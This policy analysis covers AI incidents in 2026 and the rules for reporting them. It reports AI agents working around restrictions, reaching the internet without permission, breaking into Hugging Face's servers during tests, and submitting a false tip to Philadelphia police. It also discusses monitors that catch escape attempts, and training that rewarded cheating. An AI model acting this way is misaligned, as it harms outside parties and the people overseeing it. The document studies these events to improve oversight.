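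Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. The program blocks these actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent tests and found faulty settings that models had used, but no case in which those faults had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

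On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

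The tip did little damage because the police had marked it as spam, a safeguard Anthropic did not control. But Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The criticism is fair, because if a detective had believed the tip, the police could have followed a false lead for two months before Anthropic warned them.

A rule that applied only to the most powerful models would not have covered this case. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, and filling in a web form takes no hacking skill.

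Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a stronger measure than correcting each faulty setting, because it also protects against faults that nobody has found yet. But a model tested only on copies of websites may behave differently on real ones, as OpenAI had argued in July. Some failures may therefore first appear when staff or customers use the model. Anthropic is probably right to accept this risk for now, since the website owners had never agreed to take part in its tests. It will still need some way to test its models on live sites, such as those whose owners have given permission.

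### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because models gain new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

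Feakins and colleagues had argued earlier in the year that AI safety cases leave out much of the method used for safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Developers cite those industries to justify their own safety cases, but the justification fails if they leave out the techniques used there. Engineers in those industries identify hazards, assess and control the risk from each one, and decide how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues also think that most AI safety cases start too late. They want managers to begin before development, for example by asking whether a new design would make a model's reasoning harder to read.

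The objection that safety cases come too late is weaker when they cover training. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they counted training as development. OpenAI's guidelines also cover training, so they avoid this objection. The objection about method applies more to them, because OpenAI is still working on the framework that would turn the guidelines into firm rules.

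The full method could have helped in the hacking tests of 2026. A safety case for those tests would have depended on the claim that the models could not affect outside systems. The team that saw an agent go online in late May had evidence against that claim. In a properly run safety case, someone would have had to reopen the argument, and the tests would have stopped until the question was answered. On-call staff would not have had to judge a month later how serious a single alert was. If the safety case had been treated only as paperwork, nobody would have looked at it again until after the break-in.

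OpenAI's November controls include a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first is the more important addition, because the long-running model failed during staff use. But Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing a safety case into separate parts, because decisions at one stage affect the next. A reviewer who sees only the finished model's test results could miss that its training had rewarded cheating. The reviews would work better if reviewers kept one record of the model across all of them.

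The larger weakness is that OpenAI reviews itself. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of safety leaders makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders have twice stopped expensive training without being ordered to, which is good evidence that they will act after a failure, but weaker evidence that they would reject a safety case when nothing has gone wrong yet and a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

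### Three dismissals

A company that reviews itself depends on staff who report bad news. OpenAI's treatment of three safety researchers has raised doubts about whether its staff still feel able to report it. On 9 October the company confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak reported being told that the reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had worked with other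 companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three shared or which rule they broke. The company has a legitimate interest in secrecy, since leaked details of its security could help an attacker even if the employee who shared them meant well. It may also be unable to discuss individual employees in public.

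The effect on other staff depends only partly on who is right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes a warning in the letter that communications about the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". The three have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. But the fear is plausible, because an employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an outside investigator, and does not know what they did wrong, may decide it is safest to say nothing.

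That would be especially damaging at OpenAI, where a warning had already failed to reach the right people in May. A drop in internal reports would be hard to interpret, because staff might be seeing fewer problems or just reporting fewer of them. The FAA addresses this fear by publishing exactly which violations its immunity for pilots covers. OpenAI could publish similar rules for contact with outside evaluators without disclosing more about the three researchers.

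## Do AI incident rules require prevention or only notice?

The AI incident rules in force in December 2026 mostly require notice. A developer must tell a government office about severe harm within days, and under Europe's rules the developer is also expected to look for the cause. None of the rules requires an independent investigation or makes a developer keep a failed system off until someone has checked the repair.

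| Rule | What developers report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |
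| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Serious incidents", including major security breaches | 2 to 15 days | European AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | In force |
| US federal practices | "Control incidents" | No legal deadline | Government and affected parties | Voluntary |

All three state laws also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

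### California's threshold

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less falls outside the law even if it can do as much. The law defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
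- A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. This means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. California said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody is known to have been hurt, so only the fourth definition could plausibly have applied. Whether it did depends on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much this raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge both.

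Even when an incident must be reported, the developer does not have to find the cause, repair the fault or pause its work. The report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it to other parts of government. From 2027 the office will also send the legislature an anonymised annual summary. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

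SB 53 does require some prevention. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or face the same fine. But a California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures, so a company that promises little can easily comply. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits, but the final law does not. According to the same committee's analysis of that draft, a previous bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

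The best defence of SB 53 is that governments don't yet know enough to write good safety rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that acting too early can entrench bad policies, while acting too late can leave people exposed. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules, and they want California to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The need for evidence is a good reason to start with reporting, but it is hard to reconcile with a threshold that excluded one of the most informative AI failures of the year.

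OpenAI came to a similar view. The company had opposed California's SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Faster reports in New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

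A shorter reporting deadline helps only when an incident must be reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical, so a second Hugging Face incident would probably go unreported in all three.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a more useful rule by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the findings. Auditors check whether the developer followed its own framework and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

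An auditor might have noticed that warnings inside OpenAI could fail to reach the people in charge of its tests. But the auditor comes once a year and can only recommend changes.

The state laws could also change before anyone learns how well they work. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of them.

### Europe asks for a cause

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The details are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission accepts it as a way to comply with the Act. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google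 DeepMind and Microsoft among the code's signatories.

The deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

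The code requires much more after the first report than California does. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days that analyzes the root cause and any safeguards that failed. An incident counts as resolved only when the developer has taken corrective measures. This brings the code closer to prevention, although the developer investigates itself.

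The five-day deadline also starts late, because it runs from the day a developer learns that its model was involved. For OpenAI that was 20 July, so the report would have been due on 25 July, 12 days after the break-in ended. Near misses appear in the code only as supporting data for a report on a serious incident, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the warnings of May and June when they occurred.

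OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The Act's wording leaves at least one possible gap, because the definition of a general-purpose AI model reproduced in *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If an agent built on an unreleased model broke into a company, its developer could argue that it had no duty to report. The voluntary code covers "the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that it includes unreleased models, but it can't extend the Act.

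The Commission has stronger powers than any of the three states. From 2 August 2026, it can demand information, examine models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Hugging Face break-in happened about three weeks before that date.

### The federal practices of October 2026

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by AI. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists narrower rules that could apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak and no injured customer, may not have to tell anyone.

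In October three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on such cases: NIST, which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency; and CISA, which protects civilian networks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The incident may happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

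These definitions would have covered much more than California's. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access that fits the definition of a control incident. The agencies also give unauthorised contact with outsiders as an example, which would cover the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police.

The guidance lists ten practices, from preparation to public disclosure. The first includes giving agents only the access they need and assuming that they will often find and exploit security mistakes. The seventh is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Before OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, this would have meant searching for unblocked routes to the internet.

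This is the most preventive step in any of the American rules, but no company has to take it. California could give the guidance some legal force, because SB 53 lets the state accept a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the document is at least as strict. A company that chose to follow the guidance instead of the state's rules would then break state law by ignoring it, but companies would have little reason to choose the stricter option.

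### GovAI's seven recommendations

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI proposed seven changes. Most address gaps in the rules already in force.

| Recommendation | California and EU rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California doesn't; the EU code treats them as background to a serious incident |
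| Cover training, testing and internal use | California does if the harm is severe enough; the EU position on unreleased models is uncertain |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases | Neither does |
| Make it possible to tell reliably whose agent acted | Neither does |
| Specify which data developers must keep | California doesn't for incidents; the EU code requires them to keep incident records for at least five years |
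| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | California exempts reports from public records requests but gives no immunity |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU code requires corrective measures; neither requires developers to share lessons with each other |

The Hugging Face break-in shows why the fourth recommendation matters. If investigators had been able to trace the agents as soon as the company announced the break-in, OpenAI might have stopped its tests several days earlier.

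Near misses are the most valuable addition because a regulator could learn of a danger before it hurts anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, counts them as incidents. The drawback is that a regulator could receive far more reports than it can investigate. If ten developers each logged 500 near misses a year and the regulator's staff could properly investigate only 20 of them, they would have to choose one in 250. Hospitals already collect more reports than they can use, so the first recommendation depends on the third, which would give the most serious cases to independent investigators.

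Kara's last recommendation is the closest to prevention. A regulator that checks whether a company has carried out its plan can catch a repair that addresses only one suspected cause, as AECL's did after the Hamilton overdose. But these checks require staff, and the FDA often has too few to review manufacturers' progress on recalls.

### Should a report be usable in court?

A good incident report comes close to admitting fault. The EU's final report must describe which safeguards failed, and a victim's lawyer would want to read that description. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that developers are reluctant to disclose anything that may increase their legal exposure, and suggests protecting them from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Precedents include the limited immunity for pilots who report their own mistakes and the American law that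 keeps most medical device reports out of private lawsuits.

Victims have a strong argument against such protection. The families suing OpenAI may have no other way to learn what the company knew. If a developer could escape liability for the harm itself by reporting it, the developer would also have one less reason to prevent it. The comparison with pilots is also limited, because their immunity does not protect an airline from lawsuits, and an AI company is more like the airline.

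A law could keep a company's incident report out of court while still letting victims sue over the incident. Suppose a company reports within three days that its agent deleted a hospital's records after staff ignored two alerts. The hospital would lose a convenient summary because it could not quote the report in court, but it could still obtain the alerts and sue over them. The protection would lapse if the company reported late or left out something it knew.

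Even immunity from lawsuits might not produce many more reports. Hospital managers mostly blamed missing reports on staff who didn't think there was anything to report, and OpenAI's responders made a similar judgement about the alert of 27 June. A clear list of events that staff must report would probably help more. Kara's suggestion of a pilot scheme is sensible because it would show how much difference immunity makes.

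SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against "covered employees" for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

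California's AI law gives strong whistleblower protection to a small group of employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law does not include outside evaluators such as METR among those to whom employees may report, so this part of it would probably not have settled the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations. New York's AI law has no whistleblower rules.

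### Blocking a model before it does harm

Three proposals in Congress would let the government act earlier. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it relies mainly on officials recognising a dangerous model and stopping it. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes an earlier version that also included independent audits and incident reporting. Audits and reports matter because officials can't block a model if nobody has told them it is dangerous.

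The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. When the evidence is mixed, the release would wait until the developer had persuaded officials, whereas if officials only had the power to block, it would go ahead unless they acted in time. Neither power guarantees prevention, since the FAA had both and still did not prevent the second 737 MAX crash.

Approval before release would also have come too late for Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during tests. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would better address failures during testing by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who saw the alert of 27 June could have reported it to someone with the power to stop the tests. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities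 grow.

Opponents of such powers worry about cost and delay. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state rules because it worries that overregulation would discourage AI development. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument against writing detailed technical requirements into law, but a weaker one against a general rule that does not depend on any particular technology, such as requiring a developer to stop after an agent escapes and show that the containment now works.

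Another objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about a November plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that included government power to block risky training, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies can more easily afford to comply. A review costing $5 million a year, for example, would take 1% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but 0.01% if it were $50 billion. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies, as the states do for their heaviest duties. But an industry can also capture a regulator by keeping the rules weak, so a large company's support for a rule is poor evidence for or against capture.

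Competition is a more serious concern for rules that require approval before release than for rules that require a pause after a failure. If every new American model had to wait months for approval, developers elsewhere could use the time to catch up. OpenAI's two pauses after its failures in 2026 each lasted two weeks or less and affected only its own work. A rule requiring such pauses would slow developers much less than one that delayed every release, although it would apply only after a first failure.

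Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028, because the draft allows 18 months for them to start.
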